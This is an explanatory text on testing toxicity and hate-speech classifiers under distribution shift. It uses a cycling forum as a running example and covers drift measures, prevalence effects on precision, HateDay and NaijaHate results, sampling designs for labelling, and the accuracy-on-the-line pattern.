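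Chang and colleagues measured semantic drift, a change in what the same word means. For example, "drop" might mean abandoning a legal case in news comments but leaving a slower rider behind on a cycling forum. They computed the average distance between a word's embeddings in the new text and in the training data, using RoBERTa embeddings, which depend on context. The three measures overlap somewhat, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50.

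Chang and colleagues also used the measures to predict accuracy on a new source without needing labels from it. They fitted a logistic regression on held-out labelled texts from the training source to predict from the three drift values whether the model would classify a text correctly. Then they applied the regression to texts from another source and averaged the predicted probabilities. The forum's team could do the same with its held-out Civil Comments and its unlabelled posts.

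The tests used RoBERTa models for sentiment analysis and language inference. The table gives the forecast error as a percentage of the error from assuming no drop. The last column gives the AUC for telling texts the model would get right from those it would get wrong, averaged across the three settings.

| Measure | Reviews, new product category | Reviews, later year | Inference, new source | Average AUC |
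|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, structure and meaning together | 52% | 85% | 81% | 0.58 |
| Word-frequency divergence | 98% | 106% | 119% | 0.52 |
| Distance between the fine-tuned model's own embeddings | 82% | 237% | 142% | 0.78 |

The fine-tuned model's embeddings were by far the best for finding individual texts the model was likely to get wrong, but in two of the three settings they gave worse accuracy forecasts than assuming no drop. A team could use them to choose posts for moderators to check, but not to predict overall accuracy.

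The reduction in forecast error also looks larger as a percentage than in points. Across product categories, accuracy fell by only 1.04 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.02, so a forecast of no drop was off by about 1.5 points. Halving that error improves the forecast by less than a point. The experiments don't show whether the method could forecast a 15-point drop between news comments and social network posts.

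### Why a greater distance needn't mean a larger drop

The BOSS figures give a clear reason not to predict a classifier's accuracy from the distance between its training and test data. DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon training reviews (57.3) than IMDb is (36.7), yet Yuan and colleagues' T5 scored 47.4% on DynaSent and 92.7% on IMDb. The comparison isn't quite fair, because IMDb has two classes and DynaSent has three.

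Like DynaSent, Yelp has three classes, and its similarity to Amazon is slightly lower than DynaSent's, at 49.2. Yelp and DynaSent are also the most similar pair of sentiment datasets (89.0). Even so, the T5 scored 89.3% on Yelp, 42 points more than on DynaSent. The number of classes can't explain this gap, but DynaSent's deliberately difficult sentences can, since a sentence can be difficult without having an unusual topic.

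Across the seven toxicity datasets that Yuan and colleagues considered, accuracy correlates at about −0.4 with similarity to the training data, Civil Comments. This is mainly because AdvCivil is the most similar dataset and has the lowest accuracy. Seven datasets are too few for a firm estimate, but they show no sign that more similar texts are easier to classify.

Larger studies found a connection between distance and drop that depends on the measure and the task. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 distance measures over 130 shifts, using DistilBERT. The table gives the correlation for three of the measures. Name recognition means finding names of people, places and organisations, and word-class tagging means labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on.

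| Measure | Sentiment | Name recognition | Word-class tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Word-frequency divergence | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues called cosine an unreliable indicator and found no measure that was best for every task. The simple comparison of word frequencies did well, but even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation in performance drops unexplained. Their sentiment result also comes from only five domains, four of which are types of product review.

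Calderon and colleagues also used word frequencies and obtained lower figures. For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between divergence and source drop was 0.43 in sentiment analysis and 0.02 in language inference. The correlation between divergence and target drop was 0.73 in sentiment analysis and 0.16 in language inference. The target-drop correlations are higher, probably because the source drop also includes the difference in difficulty between datasets, which need not be related to the distance between them. For models given only a few examples in a prompt, the correlations were mostly close to zero.

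Two 2026 studies of AI-text detectors found opposite results on whether detectors work better on texts similar to those they were trained on. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), the more often simple classifiers confused two language models' outputs, the better a detector trained on one model's texts worked on the other's (r = 0.755). In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), three embedding distances all correlated negatively with the drop in performance, so detectors trained on ChatGPT's texts tended to lose less on texts that were further from ChatGPT's. This may be because some of those texts were also further from human writing, which would make them easier to detect.

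A small proxy A-distance between the test set and the forum gives some assurance that the toxicity classifier's accuracy will be similar on both. If a given text has the same correct label in both sources, and the source-telling classifier is the best one possible, the accuracies can differ by at most half the distance. A distance of 0.3 limits the difference to 15 percentage points, but a distance of 0.9 limits it only to 45, which is useless as a forecast. In practice, the source-telling classifier misses some differences between the sources, so the real limit is higher than the calculated one.

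A classifier can still be accurate under a limit of this kind when the distance is large. *UDALM* (2021) compared four ways of adapting a sentiment model to a new domain and found no correlation between the A-distance in each model's embeddings and its performance in that domain. The most accurate method barely reduced the distance.

### Shifts of equal size but different kinds

Choosing a test set that is as far from Civil Comments as the forum is doesn't ensure that it resembles the forum, because the two can differ from Civil Comments in different ways. If the proxy A-distance from Civil Comments is 0.9 for both the test set and the forum, the distance between the test set and the forum can be anything from 0 to 1.8. The table shows how to interpret three invented results.

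| Candidate | Training to test | Training to forum | Test to forum | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | The test texts resemble the forum's posts |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | The shifts are equally large but of different kinds |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | The test stays close to the training data and may miss most of the shift |

Candidate A is the best choice for estimating performance, provided its labels are suitable. B could still be useful for comparing training methods. But even a result like A's doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The T5 scored 75.2% on SST and 92.7% on IMDb, even though the two datasets are about equally similar to Amazon (33.7 and 36.7) and very similar to each other (84.6). SST includes neutral texts, and its texts average 19 words, compared with 229 for IMDb. The cosine similarity reflects the datasets' shared subject, films, but hardly reflects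 the difference in length.

Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that a distribution shift is only a symptom of changes in how people create, collect and select data. He distinguishes between selecting a different part of the population, deliberately altering inputs, and changes over time. All three could produce the same distance. On the forum, they might be an influx of teenage members, disguised insults and a new helmet law, and each would need a different test. In Seegmiller and Preum's real data, for example, shifts by time and by user group were similar in size by MAUVE but had very different loss rates.

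The distance also depends on which part of the deployment the team measures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary user requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large chat collection. Both prompt sets test whether language models refuse dangerous requests. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by weighted word counts and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the chat requests was 0.057 and 0.055 on the same measures, so the prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to ordinary traffic.

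Some of this ratio probably reflects how narrow the benchmarks are. Ordinary chat covers so many topics that two random requests may also have little in common, so a baseline from within the deployment sample is useful. By two other distance measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the chat requests, so agreement between the two benchmarks would not show that either represents deployment.

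Kaur stresses that the chat requests represent only ordinary use. A benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary requests but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, so the measurement doesn't show that the benchmarks are unrealistic as attacks. Kaur recommends reporting the distance to each component of the deployment separately.

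The forum has the same problem on a smaller scale. If 2% of posts are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 toxic ones, and the harmless posts determine nearly the whole distance. A test set could closely match the forum's everyday conversation even if its insults are nothing like the forum's. If the moderators kept the posts they removed, the team can compare them with the test set's toxic texts, though this will leave out toxic posts that nobody noticed.

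### Shifts that leave no trace in the text

Some changes don't appear in any comparison of texts. "You absolute muppet" may be a friendly joke between members who have cycled together for years and an insult from a stranger. If many strangers join the forum, the same words will be toxic more often, but the post's word count and embedding will stay the same.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when evaluators overlook such variables. They distinguish information outside the text, such as who wrote it, from information a reader can find in the text but a model's embedding has lost. A better embedding can help only with the second kind.

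These omissions matter most when a team tries to calculate its accuracy on the forum from labelled Civil Comments. A standard method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to comments that resemble forum posts. If some type of text makes up 1% of the comments and 5% of the posts, each comment of that type counts five times. The result is correct only if the weights capture every relevant difference. Lin and colleagues examined a more refined version that also predicts the model's errors, and derived a limit on the bias that remains:

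|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here σ is large when the visible features predict the model's errors poorly, and ν is large when the weights are very uneven. C_Y and C_D describe how much the hidden variables would add to predicting the errors and the weights, and ρ describes how closely the two additions are related. If hidden variables affect which texts occur but not the errors, C_Y is zero and they do no harm. The team can calculate σ and ν from its data, but it has to assume plausible values for C_Y, C_D and ρ until it has labels from the forum.

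Lin and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems. One set of altered problems changed surface details such as the numbers but kept the original reasoning, while another required different reasoning. The weighted estimate was too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the one with different reasoning. Most of the simpler text representations showed almost complete overlap between these problems and the originals, so an evaluator who relied on them would have concluded that hardly anything had changed.

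Hidden variables aren't always a serious problem. Lin and colleagues also trained models to perform well under an assumed strength of hidden variables, ρ × C_Y × C_D. The strength that gave the best results was about 0.8 for a set of sentences they had split by how positive the writers meant to be, and about 0.06 for hate speech classifiers moved from Reddit to Gab. The text may have captured most of the difference between the two sites, or the sites may have differed little, because the Reddit comments came from communities thought to resemble Gab's users.

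The forum's team can't tell from unlabelled posts which of these cases is closer to its own. With labels for some posts, it could compare the weighted estimate with the classifier's actual accuracy and work out how strong the hidden variables would have to be to explain the difference.

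## Testing on unfiltered data at real class frequencies

The forum's team already has the random sample of unlabelled posts it drew to measure distances. If the moderators label those posts, the team can measure the classifier's errors on the data it will process, instead of inferring them from a dataset that resembles the forum. Most public test sets don't allow this, because their makers filtered the texts before labelling them. They filtered because, where fewer than one post in a hundred is hateful, annotators who read posts at random spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. But every filter changes which texts the test contains, and some filters change the score a great deal.

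### Keywords, disagreement, length and language

Many dataset makers search a site for slurs and insults and label only the posts that match. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) measured how much hate speech such a search misses on Nigerian Twitter. Its list of 134 keywords included hateful terms and the names of groups that Nigerians often attack. In a random sample of tweets, about 94% of the 49 hateful ones contained none of these keywords. That is a small number of hateful tweets, but enough to show that the list missed most of them.

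A keyword search also changes how hard both classes are to classify. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tested a BERT-based classifier on 946 tweets and split the results by whether each tweet contained a word from a large list of hate words.

| Tweets | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
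|---|---|---|
| With a hate word | 55% of 119 | 17% of 518 |
| Without a hate word | 27% of 15 | 4% of 294 |

A test set made only of keyword matches would therefore make this classifier look both better at finding hate and more likely to flag harmless posts than it really is. The evidence for the first effect is weaker, because the 27% is only 4 of 15 tweets.

Dataset makers also drop texts that annotators disagreed on, because the right label is unclear. Models seem to miss such texts more often. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 240,000 random tweets. They then looked at the hateful tweets that the best model for each language or country had not ranked in its top 1%. These tweets were significantly more likely than hateful tweets in general to have divided the annotators. Leaving disputed texts out of a test would therefore raise the measured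 share of hateful texts that a model finds.

Keeping only unanimous labels would also leave little hate to test on. In a follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) grouped 423 hateful tweets by how many of the three annotators had called them hateful. Only 103 had all three votes. The other 320 had one or two, and the first author had reviewed them. Requiring unanimity would therefore have discarded three quarters of the hateful tweets. Neither team scored the models again without the disputed tweets, so the size of the effect on the score is unknown.

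Limits on length are common too, but evidence of their effect is harder to find. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) combined two collections with about 590,000 texts and removed about 35,000 that were longer than 60 words. It also removed emojis, links and user mentions. A test on the remaining text can't show how well a classifier handles a 300-word forum post that turns into a personal attack in its last sentence. If someone replies to another member with only a clown emoji, the cleaned text is empty. The forum's team can check the effect of length by scoring long and short posts separately.

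Filtering a test set by language can hide mistakes that would be frequent in deployment. One model in *NaijaHate*, trained on American posts, gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a common Hausa greeting, because one word of the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English. An English-only test set would exclude many of these tweets, but a classifier deployed on Nigerian Twitter would regularly have to score them.

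### The arithmetic of prevalence

Class balancing is the filter whose effect is easiest to calculate. According to *NaijaHate*, about 31% of the texts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, while estimates for large social networks range from 0.003% to 0.7%. Three quantities are needed to see what this does to a score. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are toxic. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

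precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Precision changes with the mix of classes, but recall and the false-positive rate don't, because each is calculated within a single class. The table shows one classifier, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, applied to 10,000 posts at different prevalences.

| Prevalence | Toxic posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,200 | 300 | 91% |
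| 2% (the moderators' guess for the forum) | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.7% | 56 | 497 | 10% |
| 0.16% | 13 | 499 | 2.5% |

On a test set with 40% toxic texts, nine in ten of the classifier's flags are correct. On the forum, the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would hide three harmless posts for every toxic one. For precision to reach 50% at a prevalence of 0.7% with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.56%.

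The problem isn't visible in this classifier's accuracy. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the classifier labels 94.9% of posts correctly, while a program that never flags anything labels 99.3% correctly.

Researchers who work with rare classes therefore often report average precision. To compute it, they rank all texts by the classifier's score and lower the threshold one step at a time. At each step i they record the precision Pᵢ and the recall Rᵢ, and then add up

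average precision = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the prevalence of the class. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds, but because it averages precision values, it too falls as the class becomes rarer.

*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports an extreme case outside hate speech. It tested four models on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The dataset's makers had chosen non-matching pairs that looked similar, so that the classes would be roughly balanced. The best model classified 84% of pairs from this dataset correctly. When the models were tested on all possible pairs of the test questions, of which about one in 190,000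 is a match, none had an average precision above 2.4%.

Most of that collapse comes from the rarity of matching pairs. At 20% recall, the most precise model was right about only 3.5% of the pairs it matched, even though it wrongly matched just 3 in every 100,000 non-matching pairs. One model also confidently matched a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty, probably because the balanced training data contained so few pairs of unrelated questions. A different model, trained on pairs selected because a model was uncertain about them, reached 32.5% precision on the same test. Prevalence was the same in both cases, so this improvement came from better discrimination between the two classes.

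### HateDay

*HateDay* is the largest comparison so far between curated test sets and a random sample from a mainstream platform. Tonneau and colleagues started from a collection of all 375 million tweets posted over 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. They excluded retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). The collectors saved the tweets about ten minutes after posting, so Twitter had little time to remove any.

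Three annotators for each language or country labeled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label became final. Hateful tweets attack a person or group because of a characteristic such as religion, gender or political affiliation. Offensive tweets contain insults or swearing without such a target. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

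Tonneau and colleagues then ran publicly available models on three kinds of test data. The first was a random tenth of all the academic hate speech datasets they could find for each language or country. The second was HateCheck, a set of functional tests. Each test is a short text written to check one known difficulty, such as a slur quoted in order to object to it. The third was HateDay. Average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay's random tweets.

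The table shows results for the toxicity classifier Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity. The last column gives the best freely downloadable hate speech model.

| Language | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, HateCheck | Perspective, HateDay | Best open model, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 | 16.0 |
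| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | – | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 | 11.6 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | – | 6.5 | 1.9 |

(The paper gives Perspective's English score on academic datasets as 58.9 in one table and 52.9 in another.)

Perspective had the highest score on HateDay in every language except German, even in Turkish, which it doesn't officially support. In several languages, another model beat it on the academic datasets. In Spanish, for example, one open model scored 72.6 to Perspective's 50.9 on academic data, but only 8.2 to Perspective's 34.1 on random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's lead to its developers' focus on real-world performance and unfamiliar data. The rankings probably also differ because some of the open models had been trained on datasets in the academic collections,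 which would inflate their academic scores.

According to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page, the service will remain active only until 31 December 2026, so it is too late for a team to adopt Perspective because of these results.

Perspective also scored lower in Nigeria, with 8.6 against 30.9 for a model trained on Nigerian tweets. Language models given only an instruction did no better overall. Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, both small by current standards, mostly scored below the best classifiers. In the follow-up, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues tested OpenAI's larger GPT-5.1, which achieved high recall only with very low precision.

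### Swearing, politics and missing context

Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 tweets with the highest hate scores in a sample, and in some samples, including the English one, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the top of the ranking. Offensive and hateful tweets often use the same words, and offensive ones are 2.5 to 19 times as common on Twitter, depending on the language or country. A curated dataset with equal numbers of each would not show how often classifiers confuse them in real use. If forum members swear ten times as often as they attack each other, even a modest tendency to confuse the two would fill the moderators' queue with permitted posts that contain swearing.

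Some of the false alarms contained no swearing. They included tweets that quoted a hateful remark to question it, and replies that might have been hateful but were impossible to judge without the tweet they answered.

In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was overrepresented among the hate the models missed. It makes up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample, but academic datasets concentrate more on religion and race. Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision correlated strongly with how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those in each sample (r = 0.76), but not significantly with the number of labelled texts available. With only 12 samples, several of which share English training data, the correlation is suggestive at best.

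The follow-up by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues offers a rough check because it used Twitter's own policy, which doesn't protect political groups. Under that definition, 0.19% of English tweets were hateful, instead of 0.4%. Halving the prevalence should have lowered average precision, but Perspective's was 11%, about the same as before. That result would make sense if the attacks on political groups had been unusually hard to detect, though the English sample contained only 58 hateful tweets.

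### How much people would have to read

Since no model combined a precision and a recall above 50% in any of the 12 samples, Tonneau and colleagues advise against removing tweets automatically. They considered a queue instead, in which moderators read the tweets with the highest scores. The share of all posts that moderators must read is

share to read = recall × prevalence / precision

To catch more than 80% of hate, people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which is about 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. In the Turkish sample, even reading 10% would catch only about 40% of the hate. Reading 1% would catch between 20% and 40% in most samples.

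These shares are less alarming on a small site. If the cycling forum gets 500 posts a day, a tenth of them is 50, which two volunteers could easily read. But the forum's software hides flagged posts until someone has read them. If 2% of posts are toxic and the queue catches 80% of those, only 8 of the 50 hidden posts would be toxic, and the other 42 would be harmless.

### Separating rarity from worse discrimination

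Part of the fall from 40% to 9.4% would occur even if the models were just as good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, because hate is rarer in HateDay than in the academic datasets. The fall therefore doesn't show that the models are four times worse at recognising hate in real tweets. Scores on the functional tests also depend on how common hate is. If two thirds of the cases in such a test are hateful, a model that assigns scores at random already gets 67%.

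An evaluator with both a curated and a random test set can separate the two causes as follows.

1. On the curated set, record the recall and the false-positive rate at every threshold.
2. Put these rates into the formula for precision, but with the prevalence of the random sample. The area under the new curve is the average precision the classifier would have if only the class frequencies had changed.
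3. Compare this adjusted figure with the average precision on the random sample. The difference between the original and the adjusted figure is due to rarity, and whatever remains is due to a change in discrimination.

The same calculation works at a single threshold. The classifier with 80% recall has a precision of 91% on a curated set, and adjusting the prevalence from 40% to 0.7% lowers that to 10%. Suppose the team then measures a precision of 6% (an invented figure) on random posts, at a threshold that again gives 80% recall. The lower prevalence explains 81 of the 85 points lost. The other 4 points still matter, because they reflect a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to almost 9%. Reporting the two false-positive rates is therefore better than splitting the drop into points.

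The adjustment needs a large curated set. At low prevalence, precision depends on false-positive rates well below 1%, and a set with 500 harmless texts would produce only about three false positives at a rate of 0.56%. The adjustment also can't correct for the other filters. If the harmless texts in the curated set all contain slurs, the false-positive rate is measured on unusually difficult texts, and the adjusted precision will be too low.

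*HateDay* doesn't include this calculation, but its French results suggest that a classifier isn't always worse at separating hateful from non-hateful text on random tweets. Perspective scored 40.1% on the French academic datasets and 37.7% on the French tweets. Hate is almost certainly much more common in the academic datasets, which makes a high score easier to get there, so Perspective must have separated the classes better on the tweets.

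How highly the models rank hateful tweets is another measure that hardly depends on prevalence. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. If the ranking were random, a moderator would have to read half of all tweets to find as many. The models thus ranked hate quite well, but because only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, a moderator who read the top 3.2% would find only about one hateful tweet in 22.

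*NaijaHate* provides enough figures for a more direct calculation. The study collected tweets from 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria, and annotators labeled three test sets. The held-out set came from the same keyword searches and active learning as the training data. The top-scored set contained tweets from a new random collection that at least one of ten models had ranked highly. The random set contained 30,000 tweets taken directly from that collection. The table gives the average precision of 13 models trained on the study's own labels, and of one of the best, which the team had adapted to Nigerian Twitter. The table's share for the held-out set is an estimate from the training data.

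| Test data | Share hateful | Average of 13 models | Model adapted to Nigerian Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored | 50% | 81.9 | 89.3 |
| Held-out | about 28% | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Random | 0.16% | 20.9 | 33.7 |

The scores fall as the share of hateful tweets falls. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues concluded that biased datasets overestimate real-world performance at least twofold, which is right as a warning about precision. They also report that moderators who read the 1% of random tweets that the model scored highest would find 60% of the hateful ones. With a prevalence of 0.16%, that means a precision of just under 10% and a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. If 28% of tweets were hateful and the two rates stayed the same, precision at this threshold would be 96%. Rarity alone can account for a very large drop in precision, and there is little sign that the model recognised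 hate less well in random tweets than in the held-out ones.

Models from elsewhere distinguished the classes poorly. The one trained on American posts scored 84.2% on its own held-out data but 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets, not far above the chance level of 0.16%. Perspective scored 4.3% on the Nigerian tweets. Prevalence was the same for all the models, so it can't explain why these two scored so far below 33.7%.

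### Finding enough toxic posts to label

A random sample is the simplest solution, but it takes a lot of work. To find 100 toxic posts at a prevalence of 2%, moderators would have to label about 5,000 posts. At 100 posts an hour, the speed that Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues assumed for tweets, that would take each moderator 50 hours. At a prevalence of 0.16%, they would have to label about 62,500 posts.

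Pooling reduces the work. Search engine researchers developed it to find the few relevant documents in a large collection, and Rahman and colleagues adapted it to find hate speech.

1. They collected a large random sample of tweets, without using keywords.
2. They trained five types of classifier on each of five existing hate speech datasets and scored every tweet with all of them.
3. They put a tweet into the pool if at least one classifier scored it above a fixed threshold.
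4. They drew tweets from the pool at random and had people label them.

Hateful tweets made up 14% of those labelled. Rahman and colleagues had found that labelling only the top-ranked tweets produced less varied hate, so they sampled at random from everything above the threshold. Using several classifiers also helps, since one may find what another misses. In *NaijaHate*, 71% of the hateful tweets in the pooled sample contained none of the keywords, compared with 7.5% in the sample found by keyword and 94% in the random sample.

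Active learning can reduce the amount of labelling further. People label a few posts, a model trained on these selects the next ones, and the cycle repeats. In a simulation on their pooled tweets, Rahman and colleagues found about 80% of the hateful tweets after labelling half of the pool. This is a good way to collect training data, but with both pooling and active learning, annotators never see the posts that all the models classify as harmless. Recall on a pooled test set will usually be too high because it leaves out hateful posts that no model flagged.

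Stratified sampling avoids this by also taking some posts from the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the team has 100,000 forum posts and can afford to label 2,000. It sorts them by the classifier's score, divides them into three groups and samples the top groups more densely. (All figures are invented.)

| Group | Posts | Labelled | Toxic among those labelled | Posts each label stands for | Estimated toxic posts |
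|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Next 9% | 9,000 | 500 | 50 | 18 | 900 |
| Bottom 90% | 90,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 90 | 450 |

To correct for the uneven sampling, the team weights each labeled post by the number of posts it represents. The weighted labels give an estimated 1,950 toxic posts, or about 2% of the total. If the classifier flags the top-scoring 10% of posts, it catches 1,500 of the toxic ones, for a recall of 77% and a precision of 15%. Without the weights, the 355 toxic posts among the 2,000 labeled would suggest a prevalence of 18%.

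The weights work only if every post had some chance of selection. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues drew one of their samples in proportion to the likes, replies and shares that a tweet received in its first ten minutes. Two thirds of hateful tweets received none, so they could not enter that sample, and no weighting could correct for their absence. The team would make the same mistake if it labelled only posts that other members had reported.

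The stratified sample also doesn't improve every estimate. The estimate of 450 toxic posts in the bottom group comes from only five labels, so with sampling error the true number could be anywhere from about 150 to 1,050, and recall could be anywhere from 59% to 91%. A plain random sample of 2,000 posts would give a slightly narrower range for recall, because about 1,800 of its labels would fall in the bottom group, but its margin of error for precision would be about 5 points either way instead of 2.4. If the team cares most about missed insults, it should move several hundred labels from the top group to the bottom one.

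### How uncertain the result remains

For a plain random sample with n toxic posts, the usual 95% margin for a recall r is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of toxic posts in the sample, not the sample's total size. The Kenyan part of HateDay has 20,000 tweets but only 31 hateful ones, so a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The Indian part is the same size but has 430 hateful tweets, which reduces the margin to about 5 points. The next table applies the formula to the forum.

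| Toxic posts in the sample | Margin for a recall of 50% | Random posts to label at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 1,000 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 5,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 20,000 |

The false-positive rate is much easier to estimate, because nearly every post in a random sample is harmless. With 1,000 labelled posts, a rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The team could therefore learn how often the filter would hide harmless posts before learning how many insults it would miss.

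Small numbers of positives also weaken comparisons between models. On the English tweets in *HateDay*, Perspective's average precision was 10.1% (±3.5 points) and the best open model's was 9.0% (±3.9). That lead could easily be chance, but Perspective's lead on the French tweets, 37.7% to 16.0%, could not. In *NaijaHate*, two of the best models scored 34.0% and 33.7% with margins of more than 4 points, so these scores are no basis for choosing between them.

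These margins cover only random sampling error within the sampled period. HateDay comes from a single day, and a day with a football final or an election would have brought different insults. The forum's team can label 500 random posts every month and combine them. After ten months it would have 5,000 posts, including around 100 toxic ones from different seasons and arguments.

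## Deciding which results carry over to practice

At 500 labelled posts a month, the forum's team needs ten months to collect about 100 toxic ones. Until then, it has to base some decisions on tests on public datasets. These tests give four kinds of result, and each carries over to the forum under a different condition.

| Result | Example | It carries over if |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The classifier gets 78% of social network posts right | Forum posts are equally hard, with similar class frequencies and the same labelling rule |
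| Ranking | Model A beats model B | The models keep their order, even if all their scores change |
| Gain from a method | A new training method adds 3 points | The method corrects a weakness that also matters on the forum |
| Operating point | At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags 1% of harmless posts | Harmless forum posts get similar scores to harmless texts in the test |

One of these can hold while another fails. If every model scores 10 points lower on the forum, the original scores are all wrong but the ranking of the models is still right. A classifier can also rank forum posts as well as it ranked news comments but flag ten times as many harmless posts at its old threshold.

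### Accuracy on the line

The score is the hardest result to carry over because it depends on several conditions. Some researchers have tried to predict it from a pattern called accuracy on the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues compared the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of a wide range of image models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). For most of the shifts they studied, including new satellite and wildlife photographs, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

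If each model is a point on a plot, the points lie close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as a larger change than one from 70% to 71%. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.4 (invented values), a classifier that gets 93% of Civil Comments right would get about 78% of the social network posts right, and one that gets 95% right would get about 82%.

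A reliable line would let the team choose the model with the best ID score without any OOD test, and predict a model's OOD score from a few other models with known scores on both datasets. The team might not even need labels for the forum posts. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a similar line for how often two models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a strong line, agreement follows one with almost the same slope and intercept, and where the accuracy line is weak, so is the agreement line. The team could therefore run several models on Civil Comments and on unlabelled forum posts, fit a line to their rates of agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the posts. However, the paper's main example is an image dataset with artificial fog, and the team couldn't tell from agreement between models that the moderators follow a different rule from the annotators.

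Even a strong linear fit doesn't reliably predict which of two classifiers with similar ID scores will do better on the other dataset. Suppose two classifiers score 92.5% and 93% on Civil Comments. The line above predicts a difference of about 0.9 points on the other dataset. If individual models typically fall 2 points above or below the line, the classifier with the higher ID score would score higher there only about 62% of the time.

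### Where the line breaks for text

Yuan and colleagues tested whether in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores have a linear relationship in BOSS. They varied model size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trained parameters, and found three patterns and one exception in how the two scores relate.

| As the ID score rises, the OOD score | Pairs of datasets |
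|---|---|
| Rises along a straight line | All pairs for sentiment and name recognition, most for toxicity |
| Rises slowly, then quickly | Question answering |
| Falls, then rises | Mainly language inference |
| Falls | Civil Comments to AdvCivil |

For most of the sentiment and toxicity pairs, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores followed a straight line, so models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores too. But the slope was below 1, so the gap between the two scores widened as models improved. A team that picks the model with the smallest drop may therefore pick the weakest one. Comparing OOD scores avoids this problem.

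Yuan and colleagues suggest that a shortcut causes the pattern in language inference. In their account, models of middling ability learn to look for words the two texts share, which helps on the training source but hurts elsewhere, and better models learn to ignore this cue. In their example, OOD accuracies ranged from about 28% to 38%, close to the 33% that guessing would give, so the fall and rise are small.

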